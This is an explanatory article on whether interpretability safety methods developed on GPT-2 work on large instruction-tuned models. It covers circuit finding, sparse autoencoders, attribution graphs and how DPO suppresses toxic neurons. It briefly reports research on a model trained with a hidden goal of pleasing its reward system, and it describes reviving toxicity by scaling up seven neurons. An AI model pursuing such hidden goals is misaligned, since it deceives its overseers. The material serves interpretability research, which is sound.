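# Do interpretability-based safety methods developed on small models such as GPT-2 work on instruction-tuned models of 7 billion parameters and more?

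## What is being scaled, and why did the work begin with GPT-2?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Engineers design how a language model is trained but don't directly specify what it learns, and the purpose of the resulting numerical weights isn't apparent from looking at them. Researchers try to work out that purpose by recording a model's internal values, changing them and measuring the effect on the output. Many hope to use this work to make models safer. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 70 works that connect interpretation with hallucination, harmful output, bias or leaks of private data.

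Much of the early interpretability work on language models used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is a *base model*, meaning it was trained only to predict the next piece of text. The chat systems people use today are *instruction-tuned*, meaning developers have trained a base model further to follow requests and, usually, to refuse harmful ones. An instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) is fairly small by current standards, but it is still more than fifty times the size of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. Whether safety methods carry over from the small model to the large ones depends on how the models differ and on what counts as carrying over.

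### How a transformer computes

GPT-2 and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. In GPT-2 small the list has 768 entries. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

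$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer, Attn is the output of the layer's attention heads, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that output is added, and MLP is the output of the feed-forward block. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can separate it into its terms and examine how much each component contributed.

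*Attention heads* move information between token positions. At each position, a head compares a query vector with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average the value vectors from the same positions, applies a linear transformation to the average, and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that the query and key matrices determine which positions a head draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves.

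*MLP neurons* work on one position at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream and puts it through a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for more likely tokens.

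### The methods

A *circuit* is a small part of a model's computational graph, such as a few attention heads and the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers often look for circuits with *activation patching*, in which they replace an internal value with the value it had on another input and measure the change in output.

TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for a widely used software library, works through a case on GPT-2 small. In one prompt John and Mary go to a store and Mary hands over some milk, so the sentence should end with "John". In a second prompt John hands it over, and the right ending is "Mary". The logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary" comes to 4.276 on the first prompt and −2.738 on the second. The code then runs the second prompt many times, each time pasting in the residual stream from the first prompt at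 a single layer and position, and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - (-2.738)}{4.276 - (-2.738)}$$

A score near 0 means the pasted value made no difference, and a score near 1 means it restored the first answer. In the early layers, the scores are high at the position of the giver's name. In later layers, the high scores are at the end of the sentence, which suggests that heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information there.

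A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), it turns an activation vector $x$ into coefficients $f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$ and rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}f(x) + b_{dec}$. Training penalises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the number of nonzero coefficients. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a dictionary item, or *feature*, which researchers hope stands for one concept. Each dictionary in the 2024 release *GPT2 Small SAEs* holds about 25,000 features for a stream of 768 entries.

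A *steering vector* is a vector that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. One simple way to make one is to average the activations over a batch of happy prompts and subtract the average over a batch of sad ones. Adding the result to the residual stream should make the model's text more cheerful. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property of the input or of the model's state, such as whether a request is harmful, without changing the model. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

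*Unlearning* means removing chosen knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The developer uses a *forget set*, the data whose influence should be removed, and a *retain set*, the data on which the model's performance must not drop. For example, the forget set might contain instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, and the retain set might contain ordinary biology.

### Why GPT-2 small became the standard subject

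Most of these methods need access to a model's internals, and OpenAI published GPT-2's weights. GPT-2 small also has only 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, which is few enough to search thoroughly. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) takes a pool of 14 heads and tests all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The best pair of heads scores 0.466, below the threshold of 0.9, and the smallest circuit for the task has exactly three heads. Exact results like this are hard to get on a model with a thousand heads. The paper also uses five more copies of GPT-2 small, which a Stanford project trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. Researchers can use such copies to check whether a finding is an accident of one training run.

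Researchers also built tools suited to GPT-2. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a library for what he called "GPT-2 Style" models, which lets users record any internal value and overwrite it during a run. The library's documentation, *Transformer Lens*, tells newcomers that many important open problems need only a small model and a notebook in Colab, Google's browser-based coding service. A single cheap GPU is enough. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page, part of a public catalogue of features, lists ready-made dictionaries for the model dated from December 2023 to November 2026.

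Published results then gave researchers another reason to keep using GPT-2. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) evaluates circuit-finding methods on tasks with known reference circuits, and three of those tasks use GPT-2 small. The model also did not always count as small. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, a report from the winter of 2023–24, describes scaling up to it from a two-layer transformer.

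GPT-2 small is of limited use for safety research because it cannot follow instructions and was not trained to refuse anything. Given a harmful request, it continues the text. A researcher who wants to know how refusal works must therefore either train some safety behaviour into the model first or study a stand-in for that behaviour.

### What changes between GPT-2 small and a large chat model

Instruction-tuned models of 7 billion parameters or more differ from GPT-2 small in much more than size. One example is the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model family.

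| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 8 billion |
| Training text | web pages | a far larger mixture, including code |
| Word order | a position vector added to the stream at the start | a rotation of queries and keys inside each head |
| Attention | every head has its own keys and values | groups of heads share keys and values |
| MLP neurons | one weighted sum per neuron | two weighted sums, multiplied (gated) |
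| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Post-training | none | instruction following and refusals |

Several of the differences in these rows directly affect the methods. A researcher can interpret a GPT-2 neuron by asking which inputs match its single set of input weights. A gated neuron has two sets, and its activation depends on the product of their outputs. That product can be strongly negative, so the same neuron may add its output vector on one input and subtract it on another. A GPT-2 activation barely goes below zero. Where heads share keys and values, patching one set of keys changes several heads at once.

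The models also differ in normalisation, the rescaling step that the equation above leaves out. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their spread, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction. Lieberum and colleagues note that Google's Gemma 2 models apply RMSNorm at both the start and the end of each attention and MLP block, whereas GPT-2 normalises only the input to a block.

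If a method works on GPT-2 small and fails on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the failure alone does not show that size is the cause, because size is only one of the seven differences in the table. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a shortfall that size does not seem to explain. Goodfire wanted an SAE for a chat application built on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Training on a non-chat model or on general web text produced interesting features, but they transferred less well to chat than features learned from real conversations. Goodfire's researchers suspect that many of the features that matter for behaviour occur on the special tokens that mark up a chat. They give no figures for the comparison, so it is best treated as an engineering impression.

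Telling the causes apart requires experiments that vary one row at a time, and a few exist. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) runs its main tests on GPT-2 small but adds an exploratory comparison of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with its instruction-tuned version. The two models have the same size and architecture and differ only in post-training. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) isolates normalisation by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to run without LayerNorm, which takes 1.5 GPU hours for the smallest, and comparing them with copies that keep it.

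Researchers more often assume that findings from small models carry over to larger ones. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares GPT-2 small to a laboratory mouse and argues that well-tested results on it "can be easily transferred to most LLMs" because its architecture is representative. The comparison doesn't support so strong a claim, since a vaccine that protects mice still has to be tested in humans.

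### Three meanings of transfer

Part of the trouble is that "transfer" can refer to the technique, the explanation or the safety effect.

The technique transfers if it runs on the larger model and returns a result. Activation patching needs only a program that can record and overwrite a model's internal values, so with enough memory it runs on a model with 8 billion parameters much as it does on one with 124 million.

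The explanation transfers if it is also true of the large model. For example, certain attention heads in GPT-2 small move a name to the end of the sentence. A larger model may do this with similar heads or in a quite different way, and researchers have to analyze the larger model to find out.

The safety effect transfers only if the method also makes the larger model safer. For example, if a steering vector makes GPT-2's text less toxic, the same procedure would have to make a large chat model less harmful in actual use without worsening its answers to ordinary questions.

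Success in one of these respects does not guarantee success in the others. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers may identify and causally validate a mechanism but still be unable to use it to control the behaviour reliably, and that an intervention that steers one model may fail on another. Conversely, a steering vector can work without anyone knowing why.

A technique can find a feature that predicts a model's failures without explaining them, as a May 2026 audit of GPT-2 small shows. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) searched for SAE features that respond differently when the model gets the John-and-Mary task wrong. The audit ran 300 prompts on a laptop, and the model answered 79.7% correctly. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object being given was "the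 keys", and on those prompts the model failed 93.3% of the time, against 7.5% on the rest. The label makes it tempting to conclude that the model failed because it confused two senses of "keys".

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then tested that explanation, and it did not hold up:

- Removing the feature from the residual stream did not rescue the answers. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%.
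- A probe on the raw activations predicted failure as well as the top 100 features did, scoring 0.929 against 0.927 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Across five random seeds for generating the prompts, the model kept failing on "the keys", but this feature came out on top only once.

So the explanation failed even within GPT-2 small. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write in their discussion section that the same code runs on any model with a suitable SAE. They say instruction-tuned models would require a real agent task and access to a GPU, and they call both changes "straightforward" but add that they have not run them. This is a reasonable enough forecast about the technique. They do not extend it to their findings, and they concede in their limitations section that the empirical content does not generalise on its own.

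Fewer instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models have SAEs than the paper suggests. The paper says Gemma Scope covers instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but those are the sizes of Gemma 3, a later family. The original Gemma Scope covers only one instruction-tuned model, Gemma 2 9B, at three of its 42 layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3 at every layer, and Google's release page for one of the sizes, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, confirms that both base and instruction-tuned versions have SAEs.

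The paper also points readers to Goodfire's programming interface for Llama 3, which Goodfire had marked as deprecated in February 2026. Goodfire's downloadable SAEs cover only layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The Gemma 3 family would be the best starting point for repeating the audit on a large chat model with a free choice of layer. It would also let researchers vary size and instruction tuning separately.

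## Do circuit-finding techniques work on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters?

The best-known circuit in a language model handles the John-and-Mary task, known as *indirect object identification*. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced it through 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Researchers have since looked for circuits in models of up to 70 billion parameters, some of them instruction-tuned. The techniques have generally run on these larger models, but have produced less complete explanations than they did for GPT-2 small.

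### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues generated sentences for this task from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. In the example used below, John does the giving, so the missing last word is "Mary". Over 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap was 3.56. (The lower success rate in the audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi comes from a different and much smaller set of prompts.)

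A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any name that appears twice and writing down the one that is left. The circuit does something similar with three main kinds of head:

- *Duplicate-token heads* work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where.
- *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) work at the end of the sentence. They pick up this record and alter the queries of later heads, so that those heads attend less to "John".
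- *Name-mover heads* also work at the end of the sentence. They attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, which raises the logit for "Mary".

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with *path patching*, a variant of activation patching. Ordinary patching passes the replaced value to every later component, while path patching sends it only along chosen connections, such as the route from one head to the logits that passes through no other head. The replacement values came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, which removes the information the task depends on.

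The researchers patched the path from each head to the logits and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that strongly favoured the right name. On average, these heads gave that name 59% of their attention. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed names through the heads' weights. The original name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then used patching to find which heads affect the queries of these three, and identified four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8.

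In a basic test of faithfulness, the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with that head's average output, and the circuit kept 87% of the gap between the two names. Removing all three name-mover heads reduced the gap by only 5%, because other heads, which Wang and colleagues call backup name movers, took over. They added eight of these to the circuit, but it did worse on a stricter test, in which they looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For the worst sets they found, the two differed by 3.09, most of the original gap of 3.56. The explanation therefore misses some of what the model does on this task, and the study left the role of the MLP blocks largely unexamined.

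The explanation did yield a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. They also did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small set of heads that acted directly on the output. Not all of these heads attended to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

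### Total and direct effects

A component can affect the output in two ways. The vector it adds to the residual stream goes into the final sum that determines the logits, and later layers also use that vector to compute their own outputs. The first contribution is the *direct effect*, and the *total effect* includes both. An S-inhibition head has little direct effect on the logits because it only changes where the name mover heads attend, but its total effect is large.

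Activation patching measures total effects and needs a separate run for each component. Direct effects on the logits are easier to get, because one run yields all of them. The formula, known as *logit attribution*, appears in this form in a study of a much larger model, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* by Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023):

$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\, W_U f(p)$$

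Here $f(p)$ is the vector that the component adds on prompt $p$, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, and $\mathrm{RMS}_p$ is the number by which RMSNorm divides the final residual stream. If we treat that number as fixed, we can compute each component's share of the logits by multiplication.

### Multiple choice at 70 billion parameters

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied logit attribution and activation patching to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each. The study therefore tests the effect of size but not of instruction tuning.

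The team wanted a task that smaller models could not do, so they chose MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on many subjects with four options labelled A to D. The table gives the accuracy of three Chinchilla models when given five worked examples before each question. Guessing would score 25%.

| Parameters | Scored by the letter | Scored by the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
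| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model does a little better than chance when it only has to favour the text of the correct answer, but it cannot connect that text to the answer's letter. It also fails a test that requires no knowledge, only choosing the option that matches a given word. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data. Many later models of about 7 billion parameters answer such questions well, so the jump in performance between 7 and 70 billion parameters is specific to this family.

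To see how the model chooses among the letters, the team took each component's contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D and subtracted the mean of the four:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{net}}(p) = \Delta_{ABCD}(p) - \mathrm{mean}\left[\Delta_{ABCD}(p)\right]$$

They averaged each component's direct effect on the correct letter over 128 questions, from six topics on which Chinchilla does well. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks, accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. They then ran the model on one question but replaced the values of these 45 components with those from a second question. The model recovered most of its usual accuracy when scored against the second question's answers.

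The direct and total effects of single components matched only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the team could not explain why. One head in layer 24 had an unusually large total effect because it carries information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where other heads, which the team calls *correct letter heads*, use it to attend to the matching letter and copy that letter to the output. Some heads always attended to the same letter, and others spread their attention over all four.

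### What the correct letter heads match

Lieberum and colleagues next tried to say what information the correct letter heads use. The team split each query $q$ and each key $k$ into an average, marked $\mu$, and a remainder, marked $\delta$:

$$q \cdot k = (q_\mu + q_\delta) \cdot (k_\mu + k_\delta)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and only the product of the two remainders carried much information about which letter was right. The three directions in which the remainders varied most captured roughly 65–80% of their variance, and heads restricted to those directions worked as well as before on ordinary questions. In this three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct letter pointed towards the matching corner.

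The team altered the prompts to test whether the directions stand for "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the opening sentence made no significant difference. When random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced the usual letters, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, a measure of prediction error. With the numerals 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads appear to use both position in the list and the particular letters A to D.

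The techniques transferred to Chinchilla, a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, but they gave only a partial explanation. Lieberum and colleagues call their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". They also did not explain how Chinchilla works out which answer is right. That is probably the more important part for safety research, because knowing which attention heads copy out the answer's letter does little to explain why a model gave a false answer.

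### Does the same algorithm appear at different sizes?

The Chinchilla study cannot show whether a mechanism stays the same as models grow, because the smaller models cannot do the task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits for the same tasks in Pythia base models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which share a design and training set. They used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. For each model, they kept the smallest circuit they could find that retained at least 80% of the model's performance.

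The algorithm for indirect object identification was broadly the same from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. (The 70-million model never learned the task.) All of these models used name-mover heads and S-inhibition heads, together with *copy-suppression heads*, which lower the logits of names that have already appeared. There were some differences:

- The 160-million model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones did.
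- Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name. In GPT-2 small, similar heads lower the right one.
- Circuits in larger models tended to have more components.

The heads doing a particular job could also change during training. One head in the 160-million-parameter model became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training text and stopped being one after about 30 billion. Other heads took its place, and performance stayed stable.

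This is good evidence that an explanation can transfer when it describes an algorithm. A list of particular heads is much less likely to transfer, since it may not even hold for a later checkpoint of the same model. But Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because it required too much compute, so the comparison does not cover the sizes at issue here. They also used only tasks that small models can do, and they expect that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

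None of the Pythia models were instruction-tuned. The closest evidence on instruction tuning comes from Prakash and colleagues (2024), who compared circuits in base and fine-tuned models of 7 billion parameters and found that fine-tuning strengthened mechanisms the base model already had.

### Circuits in instruction-tuned models

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues searched for circuits in the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta. They asked whether the model evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and True" the same way when given an instruction as when given three worked examples.

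Their method, Edge Pruning, treats the search for a circuit as a training problem. Each connection from a component $j$ to a later component $i$ gets an adjustable number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and the input to component $i$ becomes

$$\sum_{j<i} \left[ z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right]$$

where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the real prompt and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on an altered prompt with a different answer. A value of 1 keeps the connection, and a value of 0 replaces what it carries with misleading information. Training adjusts these numbers so that the output stays close to the full model's while as few connections as possible remain. Afterwards, the method rounds each number to 0 or 1.

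The circuit for instructions kept 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million connections and reached 79.25% accuracy, against 82% for the full model. The circuit for worked examples reached 87.25%, against 89.25%. The two circuits shared 653 connections, and each reached about 75% accuracy on the other kind of prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses largely the same mechanism in both cases.

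They do not say what that mechanism is. They examined only a small region of the circuit by hand, found some curious behaviour and offered a conjecture about it. They also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent the computation. The technique therefore finds a small, accurate circuit in a 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, but at this size finding a circuit falls far short of explaining how the model works.

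Another approach is to propose an explanation first and then look for it in the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this "what-then-where". *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used it on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. The task was to answer "Yes" if a price lay between two limits and "No" otherwise, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

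The search method is called *distributed alignment search*. It assumes that an intermediate result, such as "the price is above the lower limit", may be spread over many entries of an activation vector. It therefore learns a rotation $R$ of the vector that gathers the result into a few coordinates. It then swaps those coordinates between two prompts:

$$h' = R^{-1}\left[(1-m) \circ R\,h_{\text{base}} + m \circ R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

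The mask $m$ is 1 for the coordinates to be swapped and 0 for the rest, and $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If the model uses the proposed algorithm, its answer after the swap should match the algorithm's answer after the same change. Training adjusts $R$ to make the two agree as often as possible. In earlier versions, researchers had to try different numbers of coordinates one by one. Wu and colleagues made that number learnable along with $R$, so that the search would be practical on a large model.

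They tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly. The table shows how often Alpaca's answers agreed with each algorithm at the best layer and position, and roughly how often they agreed with a random rotation.

| Intermediate result | Best agreement | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
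| the midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| the two limits as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca seems to compare the price with each limit. The finding held when Wu and colleagues kept the learned rotation but changed the price limits, added irrelevant text to the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". On an untrained model of the same size, the search reached up to 69% agreement by chance, but agreement fell to zero on the transfer checks. Wu and colleagues suggest that very large models may be especially prone to such accidental matches, which makes the checks more important as models grow.

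### Right answers by the wrong route

The search could also succeed because a swap produces an activation vector that never occurs when the model reads ordinary text. If that vector activates neurons that are normally inactive, and they happen to push the model towards the expected answer, the swap will look like a success but won't be evidence of how the model usually works.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a paper from September 2026, measures this risk by planting such hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit has a threshold just above the highest value it would receive on any test prompt, so in normal use it stays inactive and doesn't change the model's answers. The researchers can switch the pathways off to tell whether an intervention depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two main tasks: choosing "he" or "she" for a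 person mentioned earlier, and choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun.

When the researchers trained distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways, much of its success came through those pathways. The table shows the range of this share across three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal activity.

| Model | Pronoun task | Verb task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
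| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Testing only GPT-2 small on the verb task would make the problem look minor. The two Pythia models provide the fairest comparison of sizes, and the share is roughly twice as high in the 6.9-billion-parameter model as in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. This is a warning sign, but two models and two tasks are too few to establish a trend.

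The planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. To estimate that, the researchers tested unmodified models and limited every later neuron to the range it shows on ordinary prompts with the same answer. This should shrink the effect of any intervention that depends on abnormal activity. For each model and task, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed this test. The main exception came when the researchers made the search find a direction other than the one it would normally use. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task then depended on abnormal activity. Pythia-6.9B had no such cases among 2,232 successes.

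The test misses nearly all wrong-route successes when each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. It caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with at least 80% when planted pathways pushed single neurons out of range. Adding a training penalty made the search on GPT-2 small avoid most of the planted pathways, but the penalty was not tried on the larger models. The paper's only check on instruction tuning used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and plain text instead of chat prompts. In that model, one of 599 successes depended on abnormal activity, compared with none of 591 in the base version.

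These results leave the Alpaca finding plausible but not certain. The transfer checks by Wu and colleagues make it unlikely that the match depends on particular prices or output words, but they do not measure whether the swapped vectors caused abnormal activity in later layers. The low rates for standard interventions in other models are reassuring, but a researcher would have to run the newer test on Alpaca to know.

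### Attribution graphs on a production model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method that needs no proposed algorithm and uses features instead of whole heads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a *cross-layer transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

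$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the approximation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$. For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. An *attribution graph* shows these effects as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the output. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

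An uncorrected imitation of an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded cases where the original was wrong or very confident. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers check by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder of 30 million features to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features led to "Austin". Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones made the model answer "Sacramento". A direct path also led from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model reasoned in two steps and used a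 shortcut at the same time. In about half of the poems they examined, features for a rhyming word were active before the model began the line ending in that word.

Fine-tuning appears to have given the model general "harmful request" features, which draw on features it learned in its original training for specific kinds of harmful content. The researchers also studied a model that had learned a hidden goal of pleasing the system that scored its answers in training. Features for that system's biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant.

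The method succeeds much less often than these examples suggest. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Anthropic's announcement describes the tasks as simple and chosen to represent ten important behaviours. The researchers also warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

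Other groups can now use the method on models with public weights. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses the open library circuit-tracer and keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final logit. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents another open library for both the transcoders and the graphs.

The study that used circuit-tracer also holds attention fixed. Its graphs can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to one word rather than another. Such graphs would leave out a central part of the GPT-2 small circuit, the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name mover heads attend.

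## Does an explanation of safety training found in GPT-2 hold in larger models?

Safety researchers want to know what training changes in a model when it makes the model better behaved, because that affects how easily someone could reverse the improvement. Toxic text is the clearest test case. Researchers proposed an explanation of how a common training method makes a GPT-2 model less toxic, then looked for the same mechanism in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

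### Direct preference optimisation

The training method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. A developer collects prompts $x$ and, for each one, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected continuation $y_-$. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

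Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred continuation more likely than the frozen copy does, and the rejected one less likely. $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

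### Toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and 98,304 MLP neurons. Neuron $i$ has input weights $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$. Its activation is $m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the residual stream and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, and it adds $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream.

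To find neurons that promote toxic text, the researchers trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe is a direction in the residual stream, so the researchers selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors pointed most closely in that direction. When they converted these vectors into logits, many of them raised the scores of swear words, insults or sexual terms.

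They then had the model continue 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text while subtracting one toxic neuron's output vector from the residual stream at the last layer. The average toxicity score, assigned by an automatic rating service, fell from 0.453 to 0.305, so the neuron's vector affects how toxic the text is.

For DPO, the researchers made 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. In each pair, GPT-2's ordinary continuation was preferred and a deliberately toxic version was rejected. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. The old and new values of every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic neurons' output vectors were still there, but the neurons were less active on the same prompts.

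Lee and colleagues traced this drop to many small changes in earlier layers, which together shift the residual stream away from the region where the toxic neurons activate. Most of the output vectors in those layers had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. They still contribute to it because an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, and multiplying the change by a negative number reverses it.

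They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's capability for toxic text without removing it. As a test, they multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model's general ability to predict text did not suffer. (Li and colleagues had tried the more drastic approach of cutting connections in GPT-2 small to remove toxicity.)

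The test shows that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active. DPO could have reduced it through other changes in the model and left that ability intact. The training data may also have favoured the explanation, because the researchers used the same toxicity probe to generate the rejected continuations and to pick out the toxic neurons.

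### The first check on a larger model

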